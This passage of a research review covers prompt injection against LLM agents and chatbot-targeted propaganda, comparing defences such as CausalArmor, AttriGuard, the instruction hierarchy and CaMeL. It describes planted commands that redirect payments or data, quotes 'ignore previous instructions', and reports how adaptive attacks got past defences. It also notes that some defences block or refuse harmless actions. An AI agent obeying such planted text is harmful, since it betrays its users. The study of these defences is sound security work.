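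Common Crawl is also a source of training data, which influences a model by changing its parameters rather than by appearing in its context. Finding a text in the archive doesn't prove that a model learned it. Nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation were in the archive in 2023, but DFRLab couldn't get Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, to reproduce any of their content.

Operators' own instructions are much better evidence of intent, provided they show whom the operators wanted to influence. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) studied 2,646 French articles from 84 websites linked to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation. They found apparent traces of the articles' prompts on 50 of the sites. Some traces were only stray English phrases, but one article contained a ten-point checklist in which the language model had recorded that the article condemned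 President Macron and described Putin positively.

The checklist makes the political message clear, but none of its ten points mentions chatbots or search engines. The sites imitate news outlets, which suggests they were meant for human readers. If a chatbot later repeats one of these articles, the influence could still be incidental, as with *Mandate for Leadership*.

Leaked files provide written evidence that a different Russian operator planned to influence models. Bloomberg's *Russia’s Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality* describes 73 files from the Social Design Agency, a private company under Western sanctions, that contain plans for Wikipedia-style websites, media outlets and fake think tanks to shape how both people and AI chatbots understand politics. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that, according to the leak, a project aimed at Germany had already created about 200,000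 web pages, and its plan called for "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles.

The leak makes it more plausible that Pravda has a similar purpose, but the files don't come from TigerWeb. Some are project proposals, in which the company may promise more than it can deliver. Alyukov and colleagues point out that the people running Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. An exaggerated proposal can still be good evidence of intent, though not of success.

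### Data that would settle more of the dispute

Chatbot companies could measure how much Pravda and the lack of other coverage each contribute to false answers. They have records of which pages their systems retrieved for each question, so they could run the same questions again with different search results. Suppose the share of answers that repeat a false claim came out like this:

| Reliable coverage | With Pravda pages | Without Pravda pages |
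|---|---|---|
| As it is now | 30% | 4% |
| With one good article added | 3% | 2% |

In this invented example, removing Pravda would lower the rate by 26 percentage points, and adding a good article would lower it by 27. Most of the false answers occur only when the network is present and a good article is missing, so someone who tried only one change would blame almost the whole problem on either the network or the lack of a good article. The companies would also have to remove copies of the same claims on other sites, or they would underestimate the effect of the propaganda as a whole. Records of real users' questions would show how often people ask about such obscure claims.

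The experiment would not reveal why anyone published the pages, but researchers could look for evidence by comparing what Pravda republishes with what it leaves out. If poorly covered subjects make up 20% of both the posts in its source channels and its own articles, there is no sign that it favors those subjects. If they make up 60% of its articles instead, that would suggest it does, although it could still be targeting people who use ordinary search engines.

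TigerWeb's internal records would provide more direct evidence. They might show whether staff measure success by human visits or by chatbot citations, and whether they change their pages when a chatbot stops citing them. Server settings could also help, because a site can send one version of a page to AI agents and another to everyone else, as Khodayari and colleagues warn. If Pravda did this, it would be hard to argue that its operators were writing only for people.

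## Defences that test what drove an action

Before an agent sends money, software can test whether the user's request or some outside text is driving the payment. This is a narrower question than who wrote a web page and why, which would take too long to investigate before the payment goes out. A guardrail is software that checks an agent's actions and can stop or change them, and a causal guardrail bases its check on this kind of test. Like context attribution, it changes part of the context and checks whether the output changes, but here the output is an action the agent has proposed and not yet carried out.

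Causal tests are attractive because they depend less on how an attack is worded. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a user asks an agent to add a new colleague to Slack. A planted text describes sending all the company's messages to an outside website as a routine step after onboarding, for an "audit framework". The text contains no phrase such as "ignore previous instructions", and it got past a filter that uses a language model to remove planted commands. But the user never asked for the transfer, so without the planted text the agent would have no reason to make it.

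*MELON* (2025) used an early form of the test. It runs the agent a second time with the user's task replaced by a neutral prompt. If the agent still makes a similar tool call, the outside text is probably causing it. The defence worked well against fixed attacks, but when He and colleagues let an attacker adapt to it, attacks on an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 82% of cases.

### Comparing the request with outside text

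*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) checks only privileged actions, such as sending a message, writing a file or running code. When the agent proposes one, the software calculates how much less likely the action would be without the user's request, and how much less likely without each tool result. These are leave-one-out scores, as in attribution, and the software divides them by the number of tokens in the action so that long actions don't get higher scores.

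The software flags a tool result if

support from the tool result > support from the request − τ

The margin τ is 0 by default, so the software flags any tool result that supports the action more than the request does.

Suppose an action has 20 tokens. Removing the request lowers its log-probability by 10, and removing an email lowers it by 2. Dividing by 20 gives supports of 0.5 and 0.1, so the action goes ahead. In an attack, removing the request might lower the log-probability by only 0.4, and removing a web page might lower it by 12. The supports are then 0.02 and 0.6, and the software flags the page. A stricter setting of τ = 0.45 would also flag the harmless email, because its support of 0.1 is more than 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05.

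Many closed models don't provide the probabilities this requires, so a smaller open model, Gemma-3-12B, calculates them instead. It can process all the shortened contexts in one batch.

When CausalArmor flags an action, another model rewrites the flagged text to remove instructions and keep the facts. The software then puts a placeholder in place of the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the text, and the agent chooses again. In one example, a landlord's notice contained a planted claim that the file was only a preview and that a payment would unlock the rest. When only the notice was rewritten, the agent still made the payment later because it had already noted that it needed to. With that reasoning also hidden, the agent went back to updating the rent. Across all the tests, hiding the reasoning reduced the average attack success rate from 1.75% to 0.29%.

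Kim and colleagues tested three agent models on AgentDojo with three fixed attacks. The table gives percentages without and with CausalArmor:

| Agent model | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success, range over three attacks | Running time, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.6 → 56.3 | 7.1–32.5 → 0.4–0.6 | 1.30 times as long |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.4 → 82.5 | 2.3–19.0 → 0.0–0.5 | 1.27 times as long |
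| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.8 → 86.6 | 5.1–8.9 → 0.0–0.1 | 1.22 times as long |

The extra time is modest because the rewriting model runs only when the software flags something. Kim and colleagues say that an agent with CausalArmor is nearly as useful as an undefended one, but the two stronger models' task completion rates were 6 to 7 percentage points lower with it.

The CausalArmor paper also tests its defence on DoomArena, where an attacking model reads the conversation and can overwrite the shop's database. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 88.9% of the time without a defence and 3.7% of the time with CausalArmor. The attacker tailored its text to the conversation but did not search for text that evades CausalArmor's own test.

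The paper also derives an upper limit on the chance of a successful attack:

probability ≤ T × M × e^−(β + γ)

T is the number of steps and M is the number of possible malicious actions. β is how strongly the agent prefers the right action once the rewritten text is removed, and γ is how much more the rewritten text supports the right action than a malicious one, both measured in log-probability. With 10 steps, 5 malicious actions and β + γ = 10, the limit is about 0.2%. With β + γ = 3, it is above 100% and so guarantees nothing. The formula can't show that detection works, because a positive γ means that the software has already found the harmful text and rewritten it well.

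CausalArmor could miss a planted command that appears twice, just as leave-one-out attribution can miss a duplicated false claim. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might spread influence over several passages, but they argue that an attack usually needs one decisive passage to trigger the action. They report that CausalArmor resisted AgentDojo's multi-step attacks, and suggest testing groups of passages in future. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a later defence of the same type, merges passages with nearly the same meaning before removing any, so that one copy can't mask the effect of another.

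### Running the step again with weaker commands

Removing a tool result also removes facts that the agent needs. AttriGuard, the defence that He and colleagues built, tries to keep the facts and weaken only the text's power to command. A language model rewrites each tool result in up to three ways:

- **Structure.** Text that looks like program code or a tool call becomes plain prose. A data record with an amount and a recipient becomes a sentence that states both.
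- **Perspective.** Direct commands become reports. "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent."
- **Justification.** Claims that an action is necessary become weaker. "Payment to A is required" becomes a statement that, according to the text, the payment is relevant.

Before a tool call goes ahead, the same agent chooses its next step again from the rewritten results. Its earlier actions stay exactly as they were, so that the two runs don't drift apart for unrelated reasons. The original call survives if it passes these checks:

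1. The second run must call the same tool. If it doesn't, AttriGuard blocks the original call.
2. If the arguments, such as the recipient and amount, also match exactly, the call goes ahead.
3. If only the tool matches, another language model compares the calls with the user's task and decides whether the original is consistent with it.

When the defence blocks a call, the agent gets an empty result and a warning to stay on the user's task. If it allows the call, the agent carries out the original version, based on the full text. In a test where the agent worked only from rewritten text, the agent, on GPT-4.1-mini, completed 61.8% of tasks without an attack, compared with 70.6% under the normal design.

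Ideally, one would compare the probability of the call given the original text with its probability given the weakened text, but closed models don't allow this calculation. AttriGuard uses the second run as a substitute. It compares only one answer from each version, so chance differences can block a legitimate call. He and colleagues say this risk grows in long tasks, where every call has to pass the test.

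On AgentDojo, none of the four fixed attacks succeeded against AttriGuard with any of four agent models. Without a defence, the attacks had average success rates of 16.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15.5% on Llama 3.3 70B. Without an attack, adding AttriGuard raised task completion from 57.6% to 67.4% on Gemini and lowered it from 59.8% to 54.4% on Llama.

With the defence, the agent used about twice as many tokens on Llama, and a task took 41 seconds instead of 14. On Gemini, tasks also took nearly three times as long, but token use hardly rose. The researchers took these measurements during attacks, and blocking an attack saves the tokens the agent would have spent carrying it out. The token counts also leave out tokens used by the separate models that rewrite text and judge calls.

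In the adaptive test, an automated attacker knew how AttriGuard worked, saw which calls it blocked and had up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in four cases (6.6%) on Gemini and six (9.8%) on Llama. Against the next best defence on each model, it succeeded in 29.5% and 24.6% of cases. Raising the limit to 500 attempts produced no additional successes against AttriGuard on Gemini.

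Every successful attack aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. The attacker had reduced the planted text to a hint that more information was available there. Visiting a page is a plausible step in many tasks, and a hint contains no command to weaken, so the second run made the same visit.

### The cases AttriGuard excludes

He et al. exclude attacks that change only what the agent writes, such as a biased review of a research paper. They also exclude tasks in which the user lets outside content fully determine the action the attacker wants, such as completing a to-do list the attacker can edit. Together, these exclusions removed 62 of 944 task-attack combinations.

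The test also covers cases where the user lets outside content decide only part of an action. Suppose the user tells the agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob otherwise. The page may determine which of the two gets the email, but making the agent write to Carol still counts as an attack.

The exclusions are reasonable for a test of tool calls, but they leave out the kinds of cases where attacks did especially well in the AutoDojo and BrowseSafe++ experiments. The 0% therefore applies to a narrower problem than prompt injection.

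Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) got less perfect results in *SpanGuard*, which ran six fixed attacks from AgentDojo against several defences. On GPT-4.1-mini, the attack success rate was 30.8% without a defence, 2.9% with AttriGuard and 3.3% with CausalArmor. On Llama 3.3 70B, the corresponding rates were 25.1%, 8.1% and 2.7%. *SpanGuard* promotes a rival defence and uses a different mix of attacks, so its figures don't refute the original ones, but they suggest that a success rate of zero depends on the test set-up.

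### Paying Alice

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, examine an assumption behind both defences. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Alice but doesn't give her account number, so the agent looks it up with a banking tool. The tool's result has to influence the payment, because the agent can't pay Alice without the account number. But the user chose Alice, so the tool has no authority over who gets the money. Authority here means permission to decide what the agent does.

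| Source of the account number | Who gets the money | Authorised? |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Alice | Yes |
| Banking tool | Alice | Yes |
| Outside content | Mallory | No |

An ordinary comparison of harmless tasks with attacks can change both where a value comes from and whether the user authorised the action, so a worse score for the attack doesn't show which change caused it. Ahad and colleagues therefore built 24 matched cases, six for each of four actions: sending money, sending an email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to Slack. Each case kept the action, its intended effect, the user's permission and the needed value the same, and changed only whether the value came from the user or from a legitimate tool.

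They scored the actions with a margin like CausalArmor's, which is the support from the request minus the support from outside text. An action with a lower score looks more like an attack. Moving the value to the tool lowered the score in all 24 cases with both scoring models, by an average of 1.18 with Llama 3.3 70B and 1.01 with Gemma-3-12B.

A hypothetical payment call shows why the drop is so large. Suppose the call has 25 tokens, ten of which are the digits of Alice's account number. With the number in its context, a model gives each digit a probability close to 1, compared with 1 in 10 without it. Removing the source of the number therefore lowers the call's log-probability by 10 × ln 10 ≈ 23, or about 0.92 per token. If the user supplied the number, this 0.92 counts as support from the request. If the tool supplied it, it counts as support from outside text, so the score is 1.84 lower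 although the payment is identical. In the real data, the tokens of the moved value accounted for 99.7% of the drop with Llama and 96.4% with Gemma.

Ahad and colleagues then compared the authorised action that used a tool's value with an unauthorised one of the same kind, such as paying Mallory. The unauthorised action scored lower on average, by 0.53 with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma, so the score carries some information about attacks. But these drops are about half as large as those from the harmless change of source, probably because Mallory's account number also comes from outside text, so the authorised action already has most of the outside support that the unauthorised one has.

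The result holds on average but not in every case. The harmless change moved the score further in 23 of 24 cases with Llama, but in only 14 of 24 with Gemma.

No setting of τ cleanly separated authorised from unauthorised actions. A setting that flagged no authorised actions caught only 12 of 48 unauthorised ones with Llama and 18 of 48 with Gemma. At CausalArmor's default setting, the Llama scores flagged 36 of 48 unauthorised actions but also 30 of 48 authorised ones.

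The cases are constructed, but the situation also arises in ordinary benchmark tasks. Among 29 harmless privileged actions, the user's request supported the action more than outside text did in 75.0% of cases where the user had given the needed value, and in 16.7% of cases where the agent had to look it up. These percentages are rough because there were so few actions.

Ahad and colleagues had no released code for this part of CausalArmor, so they rebuilt the calculation from the paper. In a broader check on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded against their version 3.4% of the time, somewhat more often than Kim and colleagues reported for the same agent model. The matched cases therefore test the published formula rather than the original software, which may behave differently.

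A false alarm in CausalArmor is also less disruptive than blocking the action. The rewriting model should leave Alice's account number in place, and the agent can then propose the same payment again. In a separate check of 26 harmless actions, the rebuilt version triggered rewriting for 18 of them, which took about 2.4 seconds each time. Ahad and colleagues don't claim that the rewriting made the tasks fail.

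### When the stricter check comes too late

AttriGuard doesn't calculate this score, so the researchers tested its decisions directly. They put the authorised and the unauthorised actions through it 240 times each, ten times for every matched case:

| Result | Authorised | Unauthorised |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, went ahead automatically | 70 | 138 |
| Went to the judging model | 169 | 101 |
| Blocked by the judging model | 112 | 86 |
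| Blocked in total | 113 (47.1%) | 87 (36.3%) |

The judging model blocked 85% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed and 66% of the authorised ones. But more than half of the unauthorised actions never reached it, because the second run had produced exactly the same call. If as many unauthorised actions as authorised ones had gone to review, and the judging model had still blocked 85% of them, AttriGuard would have stopped about 60% of all unauthorised actions.

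An exact match means the agent proposed the unauthorised action even after the rewriting. This could happen if the rewritten text still names Mallory and gives her account number, but Ahad and colleagues say their data don't show the cause. The data also don't show that AttriGuard blocks authorised actions more often than unauthorised ones in general. The 240 runs come from only 24 cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from blocking unauthorised actions 36.3 percentage points less often than authorised ones to blocking them 14.6 points more often.

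The same study tested AgentWatcher, which uses a language model to reason about the influential text under explicit rules. When the outside text agreed with the user's request, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of 24 authorised actions and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones. When the text conflicted with the request, it flagged every action, authorised or not. It apparently detected that the text was suspicious, but not that the agent had ignored it and was still doing what the user wanted.

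### Why AttriGuard still worked in live runs

Ahad and colleagues also let agents carry out 14 benchmark tasks from start to finish. Each task ran with no added text, with text that agreed with the user, and with text that called for a different action. Each version ran five times with AttriGuard and five times without. The table gives the number of runs out of 70, without and with the defence:

| Added text | Unauthorised outcome | Outcome the user authorised |
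|---|---|---|
| None | 0 → 0 | 41 → 35 |
| Agrees with the user | 0 → 0 | 60 → 52 |
| Conflicts with the user | 17 → 2 | 38 → 47 |

With conflicting text, AttriGuard cut the unauthorised outcome from 24.3% to 2.9% of runs. This result seems to contradict the matched test, in which AttriGuard let most unauthorised actions through.

The two percentages measure different things. The matched test counts decisions about actions that the researchers chose in advance, with equal numbers of each kind. The live test counts final outcomes of actions that the agent chose. Even without a defence, the agent usually didn't follow the conflicting text.

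That can't be the whole explanation. Stopping only 36.3% of the unauthorised outcomes in the live runs would have reduced their rate from 24.3% to about 15.5%. The actual rate was lower, so AttriGuard must have stopped a larger share. The live runs used ordinary benchmark tasks, while the matched cases were built so that one value could move between sources. Because of this difference, the second run may have repeated the unauthorised action less often in the live tasks.

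An agent can also recover after a block. With conflicting text, AttriGuard blocked 13 proposals for the unauthorised action, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user had asked. It also blocked nine proposals that the user had authorised, and all nine runs ended without the authorised outcome. The matched test would also suggest that such false alarms do harm.

The researchers predicted that AttriGuard would prevent more authorised outcomes when the text conflicted with the request than when it agreed. The opposite happened, because the agent often returned to the user's request after the unauthorised action was blocked. But the rise in authorised outcomes from 38 to 47 could be chance. With only 14 tasks, even the fall in unauthorised outcomes is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 43 percentage points. The conflicting instruction was also fixed, so the live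 runs don't show what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

The two remaining unauthorised outcomes seem to have come from a bug. In the version tested, certain blocks caused AttriGuard to skip its check on the agent's next set of tool calls. Of 168 privileged calls in the defended runs, 18 went unchecked, and two of those had the unauthorised effect. A small code change restored the check.

### Text without authority still has influence

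Ahad and colleagues kept the authorisation fixed and changed the source of a value. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a complementary test on open models. They added a statement to the context of 450 tasks and changed only its label, from a trusted current source to an untrusted external one.

A statement that favoured a different action lowered the log-odds of the right one, summed over the answer's tokens, by 2.08 when labelled trusted and by 1.10 when labelled untrusted. The untrusted statement therefore kept about half its effect. Changing the label changed the chosen action in only 5.4% of these cases, usually because the rest of the context determined the choice.

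An agent can therefore do the right thing while unauthorised text is still affecting it. Suppose a trusted directory and an old memory give different addresses for Alice. The agent uses the directory's address, so the old memory seems harmless until the directory is unavailable. Liao and colleagues tested for this by removing one trusted piece of evidence at a time. In 2.4% of comparisons, the model was right with all the evidence, wrong without the trusted piece, and right again when the unauthorised text was also removed.

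Causal guardrails may do little about incidental influence like that in the hospital example, where user B's stored definition of "last year" led the agent to give user C the wrong patient count. CausalArmor wouldn't check the agent's query under its usual settings, because reading records isn't a privileged action. AttriGuard does check such calls, but a definition contains no order for it to weaken, so the second run would probably produce the same query. A leave-one-out test on every query could in principle detect B's entry if the system treated memory as outside text, but it would also flag every useful memory the agent relied on.

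False data planted by an attacker creates a similar problem. Suppose someone edits the bank's directory so that Alice's entry contains Mallory's account number. The agent looks up Alice, finds a number and pays it, as it would in a legitimate transfer. He and colleagues acknowledge that attribution can't check whether content is genuine once the user has delegated a decision to that content. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside text may supply values for an action but not change its objective. In its example, an invoice may set the amount of a payment, but the recipient must come from the user. To pay Alice under that rule, a system would have to treat her name as the user's choice and the account number as a value, so it would also accept Mallory's number.

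## Defences that limit which text may direct an action

A rule limiting which sources may direct an action can stop an unauthorised payment without anyone having to work out what caused the model to attempt it or what the text's author intended. For example, if text from web pages may never determine who receives money, the rule applies equally to a scammer's page and a badly worded help article. Developers can train the model to follow such a rule or enforce it in the software around the model.

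### Ranking instructions by source

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained a model to give the operator's instructions priority over the user's, and the user's priority over anything in a web page or tool result. A lower-ranked instruction is aligned if it serves the higher-ranked ones, as when a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot to speak Spanish, and misaligned if it opposes them or is unrelated to them.

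To teach the model to follow aligned instructions, the researchers split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces placed at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen them. This training made GPT-3.5 Turbo up to 63% more robust on their main tests, but the model also refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks.

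The training treated every instruction on a web page as misaligned. Wallace and colleagues didn't treat all instructions below the operator's level this way, because a model that never followed them would be much less useful.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's more recent version, which has a separate level for developers between the system and the user. Let B be the set of responses still allowed, and Cᵢ the set that satisfies the instructions at level i. Starting from the top level, the rule is

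new B = B ∩ Cᵢ if any response is in both sets; otherwise B stays the same

Suppose the system message requires JSON, the user asks for French, and a web page calls for plain prose. A response can be in both JSON and French, so the model should follow both of those instructions. It should ignore the page's instruction, because plain prose conflicts with JSON. Read literally, though, the rule also allows any instruction from a page that is compatible with the user's request, such as "Recommend the Grand Hotel" when the user has asked for a hotel recommendation.

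Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks that a program can grade, such as keeping a PIN secret, while another model wrote messages designed to make it fail. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On an internal test of fixed prompt injections it rose from 44% to 100%, but on a public one, CyberSecEval 2, only from 88% to 91%. Human attackers who could revise their messages beat the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the trained one on 11.7%. Those tasks resembled the training tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would handle planted web pages. Training also made the model slightly worse at chat, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

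Agents often receive instructions from more sources than a four-level ranking can distinguish. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes giving each instruction its own priority value at run time. Its benchmark has 853 tasks with up to 12 levels. According to *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), the best of ten models got 42.7% right, and GPT-5.4 got 39.5%, although it scored above 99% on tests with two levels.

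Models also don't always follow the ranking they have. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested 14 open models and found that in both Qwen families, the system role did not protect an instruction that came first in the conversation. Training can also increase the damage from a wrong label, because a model trained on the hierarchy gives more influence to any text with a privileged tag, including text tagged by mistake or forgery (*When Context Gets Root*, 2026).

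In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue that training alone can never guarantee that a model separates commands from data, because an attacker can imitate any cue in the text that the model has learned to trust. Under their theorem, some text will fool the model with a probability above zero, but the theorem doesn't specify how large that probability is, so training may still prevent most attacks.

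### One email task under CaMeL

CaMeL, a system from 2025, enforces the separation outside the model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A planning model receives the user's request and tool descriptions, and writes a program for the whole task before the system reads any outside data. A second, quarantined model processes that data but can't use tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks security policies before each tool call.

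Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the job applications in an inbox and email the summary to Julie, whose address is in the request. This adapts an example from the same paper. The planning model writes a program with three steps:

1. Search the inbox for job applications and store them as A.
2. Have the quarantined model summarise A, and store the summary as S.
3. Email S to Julie.

One application contains a hidden command to send all the applicants' details to Ruth, an outsider. The quarantined model reads the command, but the program has no step that emails Ruth, and nothing in the inbox can add one. Other text in the applications can still affect the summary:

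| Text in an application | Result |
|---|---|
| Command to email everyone's details to Ruth | Blocked |
| Command to call this applicant the best | Can pass into the summary |
| False claim of ten years' experience | Can pass into the summary |
| Honest application so long that the summary neglects the others | Can pass into the summary |

Policies matter when a value in a tool call comes from outside the user's request. If the user had asked the assistant to send the summary to the manager named in the latest email, the address would come from the inbox. The interpreter would track that origin, and a policy could forbid sending private data to such an address. But the policy would also block emails to the real manager unless someone had approved that address beforehand.

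The program may also contain choices, such as copying in a director if an application is urgent. An applicant could then have the director copied in by writing "urgent". Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They hid fake cookie notices in adverts, because plans for web tasks usually include a step for closing such notices. The agent clicked on the advert, as its plan allowed, and went to the attacker's site.

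Outside text can also supply a bad value for a step that the user wants. In a test from *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), a forum's top answer on how to install a text-editor plugin links to a malicious copy, and fake replies support the answer.

### What CaMeL costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which one agent delegates work to several specialised ones. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models. Giving every agent its own CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, since GPT-5.5 resisted all attacks without a defence. They used no security policies, so the results measure only the effect of separating the plan from the data.

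All the remaining successful attacks occurred where one agent wrote to another. For example, the delegating agent pasted text from a website into its message to the Slack agent, whose planning model treated the whole message as the user's request. When the researchers passed outside values through a separate channel that the second agent's planning model couldn't read, no attack succeeded.

On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, agents with CaMeL completed 21.6 percentage points fewer tasks on average. With the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points. The separate channel reduced completion by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures happened because the planning model had to settle on a program before seeing any data. In several runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates or equipment and returned a close match instead, which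 the program then used. Nobody had planted that data, and an agent without CaMeL might have noticed the mismatch.

Planning ahead is harder for an agent that works from screenshots, because the plan has to cover whatever might appear on the screen. Foerster and colleagues' plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo. They report that the defended agent kept up to 57% of a frontier agent's performance when given five attempts at each of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence. With one attempt per task, it solved 28.4% of them.

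The defended agent in that study used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended one. Fides, a similar system that calls its planning model again at every step, used 29.6 times as many. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that CaMeL needed 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens for the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o.

### Fixed boundaries and lasting labels

Bhattarai and Vu propose a design in which the agent can request only actions from a fixed list. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, checks each request against written policies, so the agent doesn't need a complete plan in advance. If hidden text in a PDF leads the agent to try to email a private key to a stranger, the program blocks the email because the key is labelled "confidential". Bhattarai and Vu set targets, such as wrongly blocking fewer than 5% of actions, but give no measurements.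 They also say that the design stops forbidden actions but not unsafe suggestions.

Labels need to last when an agent saves text and reads it again later. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, studied attacks in which an agent writes planted text into its own files, loads it in a later session and then passes it on to other agents. Their defence labels such files as tainted and applies this rule:

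tainted file + model about to read it + high-risk actions still allowed → block the read

After an agent reads untrusted text it can't avoid, such as an incoming message, it loses permission for high-risk actions, which include sending messages, running commands and changing trusted memory. Anything it then writes is also labelled as tainted, and only a procedure outside the model can clear the label.

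The defence blocked every attack that Zha and Wang tried on one agent framework. They say ordinary work continued, but they give no task completion rates and withhold their measurements of delay. Under a strict reading of their rules, an agent that had read one untrusted web page couldn't email a colleague about it until something cleared the label.

Summaries make source labels harder to maintain because one note can draw on many sources. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes several systems that record where each memory came from. In one of them, TMA-NM, a note can authorise an action only if it has an authenticated source or an explicit endorsement, so rewording a stranger's claim doesn't give it more authority. A formal check supports the rule, but the protection depends on software labelling the origins correctly.

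Another system, LinEra, treats everything in the model's context when it writes a memory as a source of that memory, and deletes the memory if any source is deleted. When a model summarised whole sessions, forgetting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of the memories. When it summarised four turns at a time, forgetting the same share erased 3.8%. A taint label that followed the same records would spread just as widely, so summarising fewer turns at a time would make it more practical.

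Companies combine fixed rules with training. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) lists measures such as asking users for confirmation, cleaning web addresses and limiting which tools an agent can use in sequence. Google also trains Gemini to ignore harmful instructions in data. Gavish adds that prompt injection can't be solved once and then set aside.

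### Influence without commands

Suppose a user asks an agent which of two hotels to book, and a web page falsely says that one has closed. The agent recommends the other. It has followed no outside command and taken no forbidden action, so a defence that only restricts commands and actions has nothing to block. The same thing happens if the page was accurate when published but the hotel has since reopened.

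The BrowseSafe++ attacks on agents' answers showed that this gap is easy to exploit. Filters that look for suspicious wording don't solve the problem either. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes pairs of professional emails that differ in one clause, with one version claiming a permission the user never gave. Prompt Guard, a classifier that detects injections, scored 0.43 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

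A user may also tell an agent to do everything on a list. Ma and colleagues found attacks most successful on this kind of request. CaMeL's planning model can't write the program because the steps are in a list it isn't allowed to read. If the system lets the model read the list, anyone who can edit the list can direct the agent.

As a compromise, the user can limit the kinds of action the list may call for, for example by allowing new calendar events but not money transfers. Software can enforce that limit, but whoever writes the list still decides what happens within it.

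### What a shielded model would lose

The strictest rule would remove all influence from outside text. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss a formal version of this rule, noninterference, under which changing untrusted input doesn't change the probabilities of a system's actions and outputs. If this applied to everything an assistant wrote, p(y|x,c) would equal p(y|x) for every web page c, and every page would have a persuasion score of zero. The assistant would give the same summary whatever the page contained, and it couldn't change its advice about a drug after reading a new trial.

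Milder restrictions can have a similar drawback. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which plain false statements got past a filter. Giving less weight to untrusted sources restored some accuracy, but it could also exclude good evidence from those sources. A rule based only on the source treats a new eyewitness account and a planted rumour alike if both come from an unknown website.

Noninterference is more useful for particular choices than for whole answers. In the job application example, the emails should strongly influence what the summary contains but not who receives it. Software can fix the recipient in advance, but the accuracy of the summary still depends on how well the model judges its sources.

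The table shows the evidence on each family of defence, including causal guardrails, fresh contexts and the cleaning of stored entries. "Untested" means the studies of that defence report no direct experiment on the case.

| Defence | Planted commands | Planted persuasion | Misleading but innocent sources | Agent's own history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking instructions by source | Tested on fixed attacks: resistance rose from 44% to 100% on one test and from 88% to 91% on another | Untested; the ranking covers only instructions | Untested | Untested for gradual drift |
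| CaMeL | Tested on fixed attacks: success fell from 12.9% to 0.2% | Tested on deceptive content: fake cookie notices still worked | Failures seen in individual runs, with data for the wrong dates or equipment | Untested |
| Fixed boundaries around actions and files | Formal arguments; one test blocked every attack but gave no rates | Untested; unsafe suggestions can pass | Untested | Tested only on planted text that returns through files |
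| Provenance labels in memory | Formal checks | Tested on false statements: helped, but could exclude good evidence | Untested | Tested on stored logins: naming the owner cut misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1 |
| Causal guardrails | Tested on fixed and adapted attacks: 6.6% and 9.8% of adapted attacks beat AttriGuard on two models | Partly tested: hints without commands got through | Untested | Untested |
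| Fresh contexts | Untested | Untested | Untested | Indirect: experiments show that routine history changes verdicts, and a fresh context removes it |
| Cleaning stored entries | Partly tested, by reviewing changes to an agent's files | Untested | Untested | Tested: contamination fell from 57% to 6% on Slack, but only from 60% to 41% on MIMIC-III |
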